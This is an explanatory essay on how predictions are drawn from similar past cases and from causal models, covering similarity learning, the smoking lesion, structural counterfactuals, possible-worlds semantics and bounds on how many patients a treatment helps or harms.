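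In the simplest version of their model, each characteristic either counts or doesn't, and two cases are similar if they agree on every characteristic that counts. The agent tests a set of characteristics on cases whose outcomes it knows. It hides the outcome of one case, predicts it from the similar cases among the rest, and squares the error. If there are no similar cases, it predicts 0.5. It does this for every case and averages the squared errors, then adds a small penalty for each characteristic used. It chooses the set with the lowest total.

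In *Learning What is Similar*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) use the fall of the Soviet bloc to show how much one case can change a prediction. Uprisings in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 had failed. In 1989, Poland broke free in the first attempt after the Soviet government announced glasnost, its policy of openness. If glasnost makes no difference, only one of three similar attempts has succeeded, which is not encouraging, but if it does, Poland's is the only relevant attempt, and it succeeded.

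To apply the test to these three cases, we score a success as 1 and a failure as 0. If glasnost doesn't count, each failure is predicted from one failure and one success, so the prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25. Poland is predicted from two failures, so the prediction is 0 and the squared error is 1. The errors add up to 1.5. If glasnost does count, each failure predicts the other perfectly, while Poland has no similar case and contributes 0.25. The total falls to 0.25, so the agent should treat glasnost as important. If Poland had failed too, the agent would have made no errors by ignoring glasnost and would have kept ignoring it.

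This explains why a single success might have encouraged people elsewhere in Eastern Europe. But Poland was also the only one of the three countries that had a compatriot as pope when its people rose up. That characteristic passes the test as well as glasnost does, and an agent who relied on it would have expected an uprising in Czechoslovakia in 1989 to fail.

Using a characteristic can also make predictions worse by splitting the cases too finely. Argenziano and Gilboa imagine four cases, two with some characteristic and two without. Each pair contains one success and one failure, so the characteristic doesn't help predict the outcome. An agent that ignores it predicts each case from the other three, only one of which had the same outcome, and the average squared error is 4/9. An agent that uses it predicts each case from the other case in its pair, which had the opposite outcome, and the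 average squared error is 1.

### Same records, opposite predictions

Two agents can follow this procedure correctly and still make opposite predictions. Argenziano and Gilboa show this with twelve cases, which we can imagine as past uprisings, and two characteristics.

| Army neutral? | Economy in crisis? | Uprisings | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
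| No | No | 4 | 0 |

An agent that compares uprisings only by what the army did has an average squared error of 0.2, and so does an agent that compares them only by the economy. Using both characteristics gives an error of 0.33 and using neither gives 0.30, so the two single-characteristic rules are tied for best. Suppose a new uprising begins in a country with a neutral army and a healthy economy. The first agent predicts success with a probability of 83 per cent, because five out of six uprisings with a neutral army succeeded. The second predicts 17 per cent, because one out of six uprisings in a healthy economy succeeded.

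In *Second-order induction in prediction problems*, the published version of this work, Argenziano and Gilboa (2019) conclude that such ties are unusual when there are many cases and few characteristics, and normal when there are few cases and many characteristics. Their 2018 paper gives the exact conditions. Suppose the outcome always depends in the same way on a fixed list of characteristics, each of which matters, and the cases are independent draws from the same source. If the penalty for using each characteristic is small enough, the probability that the whole list is the single best set approaches 1 as the number of cases grows.

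Now suppose instead that the number of cases is fixed, with at least two successes and two failures, while people keep thinking of new characteristics that might matter. As long as each new characteristic has some minimum chance of being present or absent in each case, the probability that at least two sets tie for best and share no characteristic approaches 1. This is because some characteristics will fit by luck. With ten past uprisings, a characteristic assigned by coin tosses has a 1 in 512 chance of separating the successes from the failures perfectly. If historians proposed 5,000 such characteristics, we would expect about ten to do so.

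Even when there is a single best set, an agent may not be able to find it. With two characteristics there are only four possible sets, but with 50 there are more than 10¹⁵. Argenziano and Gilboa proved that deciding whether any set reaches a given score is NP-complete. An agent can quickly check a proposed set, but no known method is guaranteed to find one in a reasonable time as the number of characteristics grows. The difficulty comes largely from the fixed penalty for each characteristic, which forces the agent to choose which ones to leave out. In practice, two agents may settle for different good sets.

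Economists often assume that rational people with the same information will hold the same beliefs. These results suggest that the assumption is reasonable for car theft, where an insurer has a great many cases and a limited list of relevant facts, but unreasonable for revolutions. Two historians who disagree about whether a revolution would have succeeded may have read the same books and reasoned equally well. Each still has reason to be less confident after learning that another rule fits the past just as well. Argenziano and Gilboa leave open whether a rational agent with unlimited computing power should find all the best rules and combine them. In the uprisings example, giving the two rules equal weight would give a prediction of 50 per cent, which is also the success rate in the two cases that match the new one on both characteristics.

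Agents who make many predictions can settle some of their disagreements. Suppose one hospital's model predicts an average readmission rate of 30 per cent for a group of 10,000 patients, and another hospital's model predicts 50 per cent for the same group. When the hospitals count the readmissions, they will find that at least one model was wrong by 10 points or more. They can correct it and repeat the comparison wherever the models still disagree. This can't tell them the right probability for any one patient, and it only tests predictions about what was actually done. If the models disagree about how treated patients would have fared without treatment, the hospitals have no outcomes to check them against.

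More records also do not help when two characteristics have always occurred together. Suppose every patient in a hospital's private wing has had both a senior surgeon and a single room, while no other patient has had either. One agent attributes the wing's good results to the surgeons, and another attributes them to the rooms. They will agree about every patient so far, but disagree about what would happen if the hospital moved the junior surgeons' patients into single rooms. Counterfactual questions often raise this problem, because a new action can separate things that used to occur together.

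### Am I one of the similar cases?

An agent deciding what to do also has to consider whether it resembles the people who took the same action before. Those people had reasons for acting, and if the agent doesn't share those reasons, their outcomes may be a poor guide to its own.

Philosophers discuss this using an imaginary problem called the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Susan would enjoy smoking, but she doesn't know whether she has the lesion. Suppose that half of all people smoke, and that 40 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers have the lesion. Whether or not they smoke, 50 per cent of people with the lesion and 10 per cent of people without it get cancer. The cancer rate is therefore 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26 per cent among smokers, and 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 14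 per cent among non-smokers.

Smoking adds nothing to Susan's risk, because it can't give her the lesion. If she knows nothing else about herself, her risk is 20 per cent whether or not she smokes. If she expected the same outcomes as these people, she would wrongly think that smoking adds 12 points to her risk.

This matters for evidential decision theory, according to which an agent should choose the action with the highest conditional expectation, meaning the value the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Critics argue that a follower of the theory would refuse to smoke, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion, and would give up a harmless pleasure for nothing. Lewis complained in 1981 that the theory "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him about the theory but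 think that Newcomb's problem, the case he relied on, doesn't prove the point.

Defenders of the theory reply that Susan has put herself in the wrong reference class. People who throw away expensive things are probably richer than average, but no one would conclude that Susan must be rich just because she was considering throwing away her watch. She knows why she was considering it, and the reason has nothing to do with how rich she is. Similarly, Susan knows she is working out whether smoking is worthwhile, so she should not treat herself as a randomly chosen smoker.

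A more specific version of this reply is the "tickle defence". If the lesion leads to smoking by causing a craving, Susan can notice whether she has the craving before she decides. Among people with the craving, those who smoke and those who resist have the lesion equally often, so her decision gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion.

Defenders also ask where the statistics came from. If everyone followed evidential decision theory and it led them all to give up smoking, as the critics claim, smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The smokers in the statistics must therefore have decided in some other way, or have known something about the lesion that Susan doesn't.

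Critics reasonably answer the tickle defence by saying that the lesion might work without causing anything Susan can notice. They also point to cases where looking inward wouldn't help, because a doctor choosing a treatment has no craving to examine. HIV patients on antiretroviral drugs, like the patients on aspirin, may die more often than others because doctors give the drugs to the sickest people. If nobody recorded how sick the earlier patients were, the doctor needs some other way to remove the effect of their illness, and critics doubt that evidential decision theory provides one.

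Defenders answer that the doctor should ask how often patients would die if a doctor who reasons as she does prescribed the drugs, rather than how often all treated patients die. That seems to be the right question, but she can't look up the answer. Her estimate may also be circular, because it depends on how doctors like her decide, and how they decide depends on the estimate. She could avoid the circularity by using what she knows about how illness affects prescribing. Critics would then say that she was reasoning about causes and had in effect given up evidential decision theory.

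The defenders are right that an agent should use everything it knows about itself, and that Susan would be foolish to apply the raw figures to her own case. But telling her to look for people who are enough like her, and who chose for similar enough reasons, restates the reference class problem without solving it. Figures from a trial in which a coin toss decided who smoked would help her much more, because they would show that smoking makes no difference.

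### Does judging similarity already need a causal model?

Susan's case suggests that an agent can't tell which cases are similar unless it already knows what causes what. A second example strengthens this suspicion. Suppose a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. After some months, 80 per cent of treated patients have low blood pressure, compared with 20 per cent of untreated patients. Over the following year, 5 per cent of people with low blood pressure have a stroke, compared with 20 per cent of people with high blood pressure, so the stroke rate is 8 per cent with the drug and 17 per cent without it.

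An agent that compared only patients with the same blood pressure after treatment would conclude that the drug was useless, because at any given blood pressure, treated patients have strokes as often as untreated ones. The agent could easily learn to compare patients this way, because blood pressure is an excellent predictor of strokes. Argenziano and Gilboa's procedure selects characteristics for how well they predict the outcome. Once the agent takes blood pressure into account, knowing who took the drug does not improve its predictions, so the procedure would tend to leave the drug out. To learn what the drug does, the agent must ignore the characteristics that the drug changes, however well they predict strokes.

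The best reply is that the agent needs some causal knowledge, but far less than a model of how the action works. It can avoid the mistake about blood pressure by comparing patients only on what doctors recorded before treatment began, since the drug can't have changed that. The agent can follow this rule without any medical theory, as long as it knows when each fact was recorded. The rule isn't enough for Susan, because the lesion was there before anyone smoked and nobody recorded it. To use other people's outcomes, she has to know something about how they came to smoke. Someone who decided who smoked by tossing a coin knows this, even without having heard of the lesion or knowing what causes cancer.

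## How is a counterfactual deduced from a model of the world?

Someone who knows how an outcome comes about can predict how one person would have fared without finding anyone who resembles her.

The most exact version of this method uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and an unobserved term, which covers everything else that affects it. Pearl named his theory of counterfactuals "structural" after the equation models that econometricians developed in the 1940s and 1950s.

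Suppose a school runs a remedial programme after lessons and draws lots to decide how much time each student spends in it. Call this time X, the amount of homework a student does H, and the exam score Y. All three are in standard deviations from the average, so a student with Y = 1 scored one standard deviation above average. The model is:

H = 0.5X + U

Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + V

The lottery sets X. U stands for whatever else affects homework, such as having a quiet room, and V for whatever else affects the score, such as ability or luck with the questions.

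These equations have a direction, unlike ordinary ones. Algebra would let us rewrite the second equation to give H in terms of Y, but raising a student's mark after the exam wouldn't change how much homework the student had done.

### One student's exam

Joe had X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5. What would he have scored if he had done more homework (H = 2)? Finding the answer takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

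1. Infer the unobserved terms from what happened. Joe's homework gives U = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and his score gives V = 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75.
2. Replace the equation of the variable that changes. H = 0.5X + U becomes H = 2, and the equation for Y stays as it was.
3. Compute the outcome, using Joe's own unobserved terms. His score would have been 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.90.

As a check, setting H to 1, the value it really had, gives 1.5 again.

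A prediction from similar cases would be much lower. If the unobserved terms are independent and average zero, students observed with X = 0.5 and H = 2 score 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.15 on average. But Joe scored 1.5, while students with his actual programme time and homework average 0.75. The model lets us infer this surplus, V, for Joe himself.

An investigator with only the records could also arrive at 1.90. Students with H = 2 average 0.4 more than students with H = 1 and the same programme time, so she could add 0.4 to Joe's score. Both her method and the equation for Y rely on the assumption that extra homework helps every student equally. If it did nothing for half the students and added 0.8 for the other half, the averages would be the same, but Joe would have scored either 1.5 or 2.3. A structural model can answer the kind of question about Ana that a perfect trial could not, but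 only because it relies on more assumptions than a trial does.

Several questions about homework sound alike and have different answers in this model.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What do students with H = 2 score on average? | 1.50 |
| What would the average be if the school made everyone do H = 2? | 0.80 |
| What do students with X = 0.5 and H = 2 score on average? | 1.15 |
| What would Joe have scored with H = 2? | 1.90 |

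The 1.50 figure, which assumes that the unobserved terms follow bell curves, is so much higher than 0.80 because students who choose to do that much homework have usually spent more time in the programme, which also raises scores directly.

Joe's V of 0.75 is unusually high. Since X, H and Y each have a standard deviation of 1, programme time and homework must account for 93 per cent of the variation in scores, which leaves V a standard deviation of only about 0.26. If V follows a bell curve, fewer than one student in 400 would have a V as high as Joe's. He may be one of them, but such an extreme value is also a reason to doubt that the model fits him, because the first step puts everything the equations fail to explain into the unobserved terms, including any mistakes in the equations.

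How far the prediction applies also depends on what V includes. The calculation keeps V fixed, so 1.90 applies only to that exam on that day. If V includes good luck with the questions, Joe would have been just as lucky after more homework, but he might not be as lucky next year.

Often the evidence does not determine the unobserved terms exactly. Suppose the school has lost Joe's homework record and knows only that X = 0.5 and Y = 1.5. He may have done a lot of homework, or he may have done little and be very able. The first step then gives a range of possible values for U and V, each with a probability, and we carry out the other two steps for each possibility. If U and V follow bell curves, our best guess is that his H was already about 1.9, so his expected score with H = 2 is only 1.54, give or take about 0.2. If we didn't know his score either, the prediction would be 1.15, the average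 for similar students.

### Which facts stay fixed

In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman tried to say which facts someone should hold fixed when she claims that a match would have lit if she had struck it. He wanted to hold fixed the facts that are "cotenable" with striking the match. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the natural definition of these is the facts that would still have held if she had struck it, so the definition uses one counterfactual to explain another.

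To deduce a counterfactual from a structural model, we replace one equation, keep the other equations and the unobserved terms, and recompute whatever depends on the change. If the lottery had given Joe programme time X = 1, his homework H would have risen to 0.5 × 1 + 0.75 = 1.25, and his score to 0.7 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.75 = 1.95. We don't hold H at its observed value of 1, because homework depends on programme time. If we instead set H to 2, X stays at 0.5, because programme time doesn't depend on homework.

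This rule is definite, but it helps only someone who already has the right equations. Critics ask whether we can explain what the equations mean without using counterfactuals. If we can't, Goodman's problem returns.

### Where the equations come from

Some equations come from physical law, such as those for the path of a ball after a collision. Others come from knowing how someone designed something. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2023), a discussion of a theory by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, uses the example of a bet that a coin will land heads. Let B be 1 if you bet, C be 1 if the coin lands heads, and W be 1 if you win. The rules of the bet give the equation W = B × C, so you can know it without having seen anyone place such a bet. If you declined the bet and the coin landed heads, we keep C = 1, set B = 1 and get W = 1, which means you would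 have won if you had bet.

The calculation is correct only if betting doesn't affect the toss. Suppose the person with the coin tosses it gently with the left hand if you bet, and vigorously with the right hand if you don't. Had you bet, the toss would have been different, and we don't know how the coin would have landed. Gallow replies that the equation is then wrong, because it leaves out the bet's influence on the coin. That seems right, but someone would have to watch the tosses to learn about the two hands, because nobody could learn about them from the rules of the bet.

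The numbers in the homework model would have to come from data on other students. The lottery makes it fairly easy to estimate how much an hour in the programme adds to homework, but no lottery decided who did their homework. If conscientious students do more of it and also listen better in class, 0.4 overstates the effect of homework, and more data may or may not reveal the mistake.

So a deduced prediction usually rests on what somebody learned from earlier cases, much as Hume would have expected. The advantage of deduction is that those cases don't have to resemble the present one as a whole. If the equations learned from other students also hold for Joe, nobody needs to find a student with his ability, luck and programme time who did twice as much homework.

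### The closest possible world

For about fifty years, most philosophers have explained counterfactuals using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been, rather than equations. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C holds in the closest world where A holds, meaning the one most similar to ours. David Lewis's 1973 version allows several worlds to tie for closest, and C must then hold in all of them. Lewis had in mind questions such as what would follow if Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. Both might have been French or both Italian, and neither possibility seems closer.

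This account explains how adding a condition can turn a true counterfactual into a false one. In the closest worlds where she strikes the match, the room still contains oxygen, so the match lights. Adding the condition that the room has no oxygen changes which worlds are closest, and in those worlds the match doesn't light.

It is hard to specify what counts as similar. Lewis first meant ordinary overall resemblance, but Kit Fine raised a problem for this in 1975. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles. If he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and the mechanism fails is far more like ours than one destroyed by war, so judging by overall resemblance would wrongly imply that there would have been no war.

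Lewis responded in 1979 with a list of priorities. The closest worlds are those that, in order of importance:

1. avoid large and widespread violations of the laws of nature;
2. match our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible;
3. avoid even small, local violations of those laws.

Approximate resemblance to our world counts for little or nothing. In the closest world, history runs exactly as it did until shortly before Nixon presses the button, a small violation of the laws makes him press it, and events follow the laws from then on. A second violation could stop the missiles, but the resemblance to our world would still be only approximate, so in the closest world the war happens.

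This is close to what happens in a structural model. The small violation corresponds to replacing one equation, and letting the laws run on corresponds to computing the outcome. But the two accounts can differ on the bet on the coin. Most people think you would have won had you bet, which assumes the coin would still have landed heads. Lewis's list gives such particular facts little weight once history has diverged, and he admitted he didn't know what to make of these cases. In the structural model, the coin still lands heads because the bet does not affect it.

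### Hájek's objections

In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, Hájek (2025) argues that philosophers should give up the whole approach. His objections to the "most" in "most similar worlds" apply to any ranking of worlds, whether or not it is based on similarity. If we look only at the top-ranked worlds, we ignore others that could easily have come about. For example, he has a fair coin in his pocket that he never tossed. If the ranking put worlds where it lands heads above worlds where it lands tails, for whatever reason, it would be true that the coin would have landed heads if he had tossed it.

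Another of his examples is "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy". Nearly everyone he has asked thinks this is false, because Baghdad is not in Italy. But if we are much more likely to travel to Rome, the closest worlds where we are in either city are ones where we are in Rome, and the sentence comes out true.

Judging similarity by ordinary resemblance can give the wrong answer. Suppose you arrive for an appointment a minute early. The smallest change that would count as getting lost is a brief wrong turn, so ordinary resemblance implies that you would have arrived on time if you had got lost. That could easily be false, because the most likely way to get lost may have been to miss a turning, which would have delayed you a long time.

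Lewis's list of priorities doesn't remove the problem. Suppose you never clicked your fingers last year. The list implies that if you had, you would have done it at the last possible moment on New Year's Eve, because the second priority is to match our history exactly for as long as possible, and a later click allows a longer match. Similarly, if a radioactive atom did not decay last year, the list implies that had it decayed during the year, it would have done so in the final second. But according to physics, that was the least likely second, since the chance of decay is highest at the start of the year and falls steadily.

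Hájek thinks that a typical counterfactual is a prediction made from some point in the past, and he would use chance instead of similarity to decide whether it is true. Nobody would say that a forecast for tomorrow is true only if it holds in the future that most resembles the present, and he sees no reason to treat a claim about what would have happened yesterday differently. On his account, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if the chance of C given A was 1 shortly before A would have happened. When the chance is lower, we can include it in the counterfactual, as in "if he had tossed the coin, it would have had a 50 per cent chance of landing heads."

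A drawback of this view is that it implies most counterfactuals people believe are false. If you had let go of a cup, it would almost certainly have fallen, but there would have been a tiny chance that a freak updraught would lift it or that somebody would catch it. Hájek accepts this and compares the claim that the cup would have fallen to the claim that France is hexagonal, which is close enough to the truth for most purposes.

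Some defenders of closest worlds reply by replacing resemblance with another kind of closeness. Others, including Stalnaker, deny that they have to define closeness without using counterfactuals. Stalnaker also revised his account so that a claim about how an untossed coin would have landed is indeterminate. Hájek answers that we can't use an undefined closeness to determine whether a disputed counterfactual is true.

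The philosopher Karen Lewis has a better reply to his claim that most counterfactuals are false. In her view, context determines which possibilities matter, and people who talk about dropping a cup are not considering freak updraughts. Critics object that, according to physics, there is some chance of an updraught whatever people are talking about. If the cup would have had some chance of not falling, it seems to follow that it might not have fallen, which makes it hard to insist that it would have fallen.

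Hájek's criticisms are convincing for someone who wants to make predictions, even if his standard for truth is too strict. She needs to know how likely each outcome was, and she can't get that from a ranking by similarity. She can get it from a structural model if the model includes probabilities for the unobserved terms. But structural models don't solve all of Hájek's puzzles, because most versions can handle only simple conditions, such as H = 2. "If you had clicked your fingers at some time last year" doesn't specify which value to set, so we would have to add how likely you were to click them at each moment.

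Structural models also rely partly on closeness. In Gallow's theory, an equation is correct only if it holds in the closest worlds where its causes take each combination of values. The equation W = B × C meets this condition if you win in the closest worlds where you bet and the coin lands heads, and lose or win nothing in the closest worlds for the other combinations.

Both accounts also have to deal with how the change came about. Suppose a dam bursts and sweeps several cars off the road below. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, nobody would have died, and surely there would have been no inquiry into the cars' disappearance. But if a model includes the fact that cars drove onto the road a moment earlier, and we set only the number on the road to zero, then in the model the cars vanish and there is presumably an inquiry.

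Gallow answers that using a variable presupposes certain facts, such as that a switch is still connected to its lever, and that we usually choose variables that presuppose the normal connections. Hájek's solution is to go back to a time "not too shortly" before the change. In practice, the person using the model has to choose a sensible starting point. She might suppose that the police had closed the road that morning, so that no cars would have to vanish.

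### Do people simulate what would have happened?

People often answer counterfactual questions by running a rough simulation in their heads, according to the psychologist Gerstenberg (2024) in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*. When ball A has knocked ball B through a gate, for example, they imagine where B would have gone without A. To represent their uncertainty, his computer model adds small random changes to B's motion and runs the scene without A many times. If B misses the gate in three runs out of four, the model gives a 75 per cent probability that A caused B to go through.

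In one experiment, people watched 18 animated collisions between A and B. One group rated whether B would have missed the gate if A had not been there. Another group rated whether A had caused B to go through. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.96. Different people answered each question, so the agreement could not have come from people trying to keep their two answers consistent.

They might still have answered both questions based on how the collision looked. To rule this out, Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, compared clips in which the balls moved in exactly the same way but B would have ended up somewhere different without A. In one pair, B missed the gate after the collision. Without A, B would have gone through the gate in one clip, but an obstacle would have blocked it in the other. People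 said that A had prevented B from going through the gate in the clip without the obstacle, but not in the other. A theory based only on the forces between the balls can't explain this difference.

But when people judge causes, they consider how the outcome came about as well as what would have happened without each cause. In a scene with three balls, A hit B, and B knocked E through the gate. People thought E would have gone through even without B, yet they still gave B a fair amount of responsibility.

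Eye movements provide more direct evidence. If people consider only what happened, they should watch the balls, whereas if they compare it with what would have happened, they should also look where B would have gone. Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues tested these predictions in *Eye-tracking causality*. Gerstenberg reports that 24 per cent of people's rapid eye movements ended near the path B would have taken when they had to say whether the outcome would have been different without A. The figure was 27 per cent when they had to say whether A caused or prevented the outcome, but only 8 per cent when they had to say how close B came to the middle of the gate or to going in.

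The question about causes didn't ask people to imagine the scene without A, so the 27 per cent suggests that they do this unprompted. However, these eye movements happened before the balls collided, when B could still have continued on its path. People were predicting something that might still happen, and the prediction became counterfactual only when A hit B.

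## What can no amount of observation settle?

The prediction about Joe's exam relied on the assumption that extra homework helps every student equally. Even a perfect trial couldn't confirm that assumption or settle the claim about Ana.

Suppose a trial randomly assigns a very large number of patients to a drug or to no treatment, and half recover in each arm. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes two models that fit this result perfectly. In the first, the drug affects nobody. Half the patients recover with or without it, and the other half don't recover either way. In the second, the drug cures half the patients and prevents the other half from recovering.

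In the first model, the chance that a patient who received the drug and recovered would have recovered without it is 1, and in the second it is 0. We can't find out which model is right by enrolling more patients, because both predict the same recovery rates. If 30 per cent of the population followed the first model and 70 per cent the second, the chance would be 0.3, and the trial results would still be the same.

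### How many patients does a treatment help?

A trial does limit the possibilities. Let p1 be the recovery rate with treatment and p0 the rate without it. Everyone who recovers with treatment would either have recovered anyway or recovers only if treated, so these two groups add up to p1. Similarly, the patients who recover either way and those who recover only if untreated add up to p0. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

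share helped − share harmed = p1 − p0.

The share harmed can't be negative, so the share helped is at least p1 − p0, and of course at least 0. It can't exceed p1, because everyone whom the treatment helps recovers when treated. Nor can it exceed 1 − p0, because none of them recovers when untreated. Therefore

max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ share helped ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0).

In the clinic's randomised trial, 70 per cent recovered with treatment and 60 per cent without. The treatment therefore helped between 10 and 40 per cent of patients. The share it harmed is 10 points lower, between 0 and 30 per cent. This table shows that both extremes are possible.

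| Patients who recover | Least help and harm | Most help and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Either way | 60% | 30% |
| Only if treated | 10% | 40% |
| Only if untreated | 0% | 30% |
| Neither way | 30% | 0% |

In both columns, the first two rows add up to 70 per cent and the first and third add up to 60 per cent, so no analysis of the two recovery rates could distinguish these populations.

### Narrowing the range

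Recorded characteristics, such as severity, can narrow the bounds. Suppose that in the trial, as in the clinic's records, mild patients recovered 90 per cent of the time with treatment and 80 per cent without, and severe patients 50 and 40 per cent. The treatment can have helped at most 20 per cent of the mild patients, since the rest recover without it, and at most 50 per cent of the severe ones, since only that many recover with it. Half the patients are mild, so the maximum for all patients together falls from 40 to 35 per cent. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds in this way.

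Records of patients who chose their own treatment can also help, even though these records are confounded. Mueller and Pearl (2022) explain why in *Personalized Decision Making*, using an extreme case. A tenth of patients die in a randomised trial, but nobody dies when patients choose for themselves, whether they take the drug or avoid it. They are somehow avoiding whichever option would kill them, so for some of them survival must depend on the choice.

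The same method works with less extreme records. Suppose that outside the clinic's trial half the patients choose the treatment, and 90 per cent of them recover, while 80 per cent of those who decline it recover. The trial includes both groups but assigns treatment by coin toss, whatever the patients prefer. Suppose it shows that 70 per cent would recover if everyone were treated. The choosers would contribute 45 percentage points of that (half of 90), so the decliners must contribute the other 25, and half of them would therefore recover if treated. The same reasoning gives the choosers' recovery rate without treatment.

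| Patients | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Would choose it | 90% | 40% |
| Would decline it | 50% | 80% |
| All | 70% | 60% |

Applying the bounds to each row shows that the treatment helps between 50 and 60 per cent of the choosers and between 0 and 20 per cent of the decliners, which is between 25 and 40 per cent of everyone. It therefore harms between 15 and 30 per cent of everyone, whereas the trial alone was compatible with no harm.

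Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the general formulas for combining the two kinds of data. They also showed that if the treatment never harms anyone, an assumption they call monotonicity, the share helped is exactly p1 − p0, or 10 per cent in the clinic's trial. Data can sometimes refute this assumption, because it implies that the recovery rate among people who choose for themselves lies between p0 and p1. In the example that rate is 85 per cent, far above both, so the treatment must harm somebody. A rate of 65 per cent would have been consistent with the assumption but would not have proved it.

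Combining data in this way requires the trial and the records to describe the same population. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), the statisticians Dawid and Senn consider this very implausible, especially because the two groups must also be equally inclined to choose the treatment. They cite an arthritis drug trial whose two halves followed nearly identical plans at different centres. Patients in the two halves differed in important ways from the start, and their outcomes differed between the halves even when they took the same drug.

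*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the bounds using partial knowledge of which variables affect which. In *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, Shu and Li (2026) proved a single formula for the bounds that covers treatments and outcomes with any number of values. Their bounds are the narrowest that trial and observational data allow without further assumptions.

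### The causal hierarchy theorem

The half-and-half trial is typical. Pearl divides questions into the levels of association, intervention and counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem shows that in almost all structural causal models, even knowing every answer at one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered.

The theorem covers models with finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. A higher level "collapses" to a lower one in such a model M if every model of the same variables that matches all of M's probabilities at the lower level also matches all of them at the higher level. According to the theorem, the set of models in which any such collapse occurs has measure zero.

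Measure generalises length, area and volume. Bareinboim and colleagues treat models that imply the same answer to every counterfactual question as one model, and describe each by a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The models then fill a region in a space of many dimensions, and the exceptions have measure 0, meaning they take up no volume in it. Exceptions exist, but the probability of drawing one at random from any smooth distribution over the models is 0.

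For a single drug, every possible trial can be plotted as a point in a square, with p1 along one side and p0 along the other. The bounds imply that a trial determines the share helped only if its point lies on an edge, where everybody or nobody recovers in one of the arms, and the edges have no area. A lamp that is on exactly when its switch is on sits at a corner, with p1 = 1 and p0 = 0, so experiments do answer the counterfactual question for the lamp.

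"Almost all" refers to a way of counting models, and the mechanisms people care about may not resemble random draws. Engineers deliberately build things that behave like the lamp. The theorem also doesn't make every higher-level question unanswerable. The clinic's trial still shows that the treatment helped at least 10 per cent of patients. But *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) finds that the missing information can be large, growing in proportion to n² in some families of models with n yes-or-no variables.

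We can recover answers by ruling out some models in advance, for example by assuming that there is no unmeasured confounding, that a treatment never harms or that it affects everyone equally. Ibeling and Icard (2021) note in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that observational data are enough to recover the whole model if every relationship is linear and the unobserved terms are independent and don't follow bell curves.

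Ibeling and Icard also proved that no assumption strong enough to answer every counterfactual question from experiments can be verified by experiment. They call an assumption verifiable if some series of tests would eventually accept it if it were true, while keeping the risk of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit. Their result holds even for a researcher who could run every conceivable experiment as often as she liked. She would have to justify the assumption some other way, for example from what she knows about how the drug works.

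### Do decisions need counterfactuals?

Philip Dawid has long argued that people should avoid claims of this kind, because making a decision requires knowing only the effects of interventions. In his paper with Senn, a doctor compares a patient's chance of recovery with and without treatment. If the chances are 70 and 60 per cent, she treats. When she treats all such patients, 70 per cent recover, and no other rule that uses the same information does better. That number is the same whether the treatment helps 10 per cent and harms nobody, or helps 40 per cent and harms 30 per cent. Dawid and Senn also doubt that a patient has a definite outcome under a treatment he never received, since this seems to assume a deterministic world.

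Mueller and Pearl think the doctor should also consider how many patients the treatment harms. Dawid and Senn test this on one of Mueller and Pearl's examples, in which 49 per cent of men recover with a drug and 21 per cent without it. In this example, observational data happen to be enough to establish that the drug helps exactly 49 per cent of men and harms exactly 21 per cent. Suppose a doctor who takes "first, do no harm" seriously gives each harm three times the weight of a benefit. Since 3 × 21 is more than 49, she withholds the drug, and only 21 per cent of her male patients recover. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

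The disagreement is more about values than statistics. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) explains that Dawid and Senn's rule is the special case of Mueller and Pearl's in which harm gets no extra weight, because the share helped minus the share harmed equals the difference in recovery rates. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) calculates how much weight harm can have before the worst case allowed by the data rules out treatment. In the clinic's trial, the worst case is 40 per cent helped and 30 per cent harmed, so treatment is justified if a harm counts at most one and a third times as much as a benefit.

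*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends giving extra weight to harm by deriving such preferences from axioms, and argues that statisticians should not tell decision-makers what to value. The derivation answers the charge that these preferences are incoherent, but a coherent rule can still be a bad one. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out that when the outcome is death, a policy based on counterfactual outcomes will generally lead to more deaths. Someone who thinks that killing a patient is much worse than failing to save one might accept this, but most patients probably would not, because they only want the best chance of surviving.

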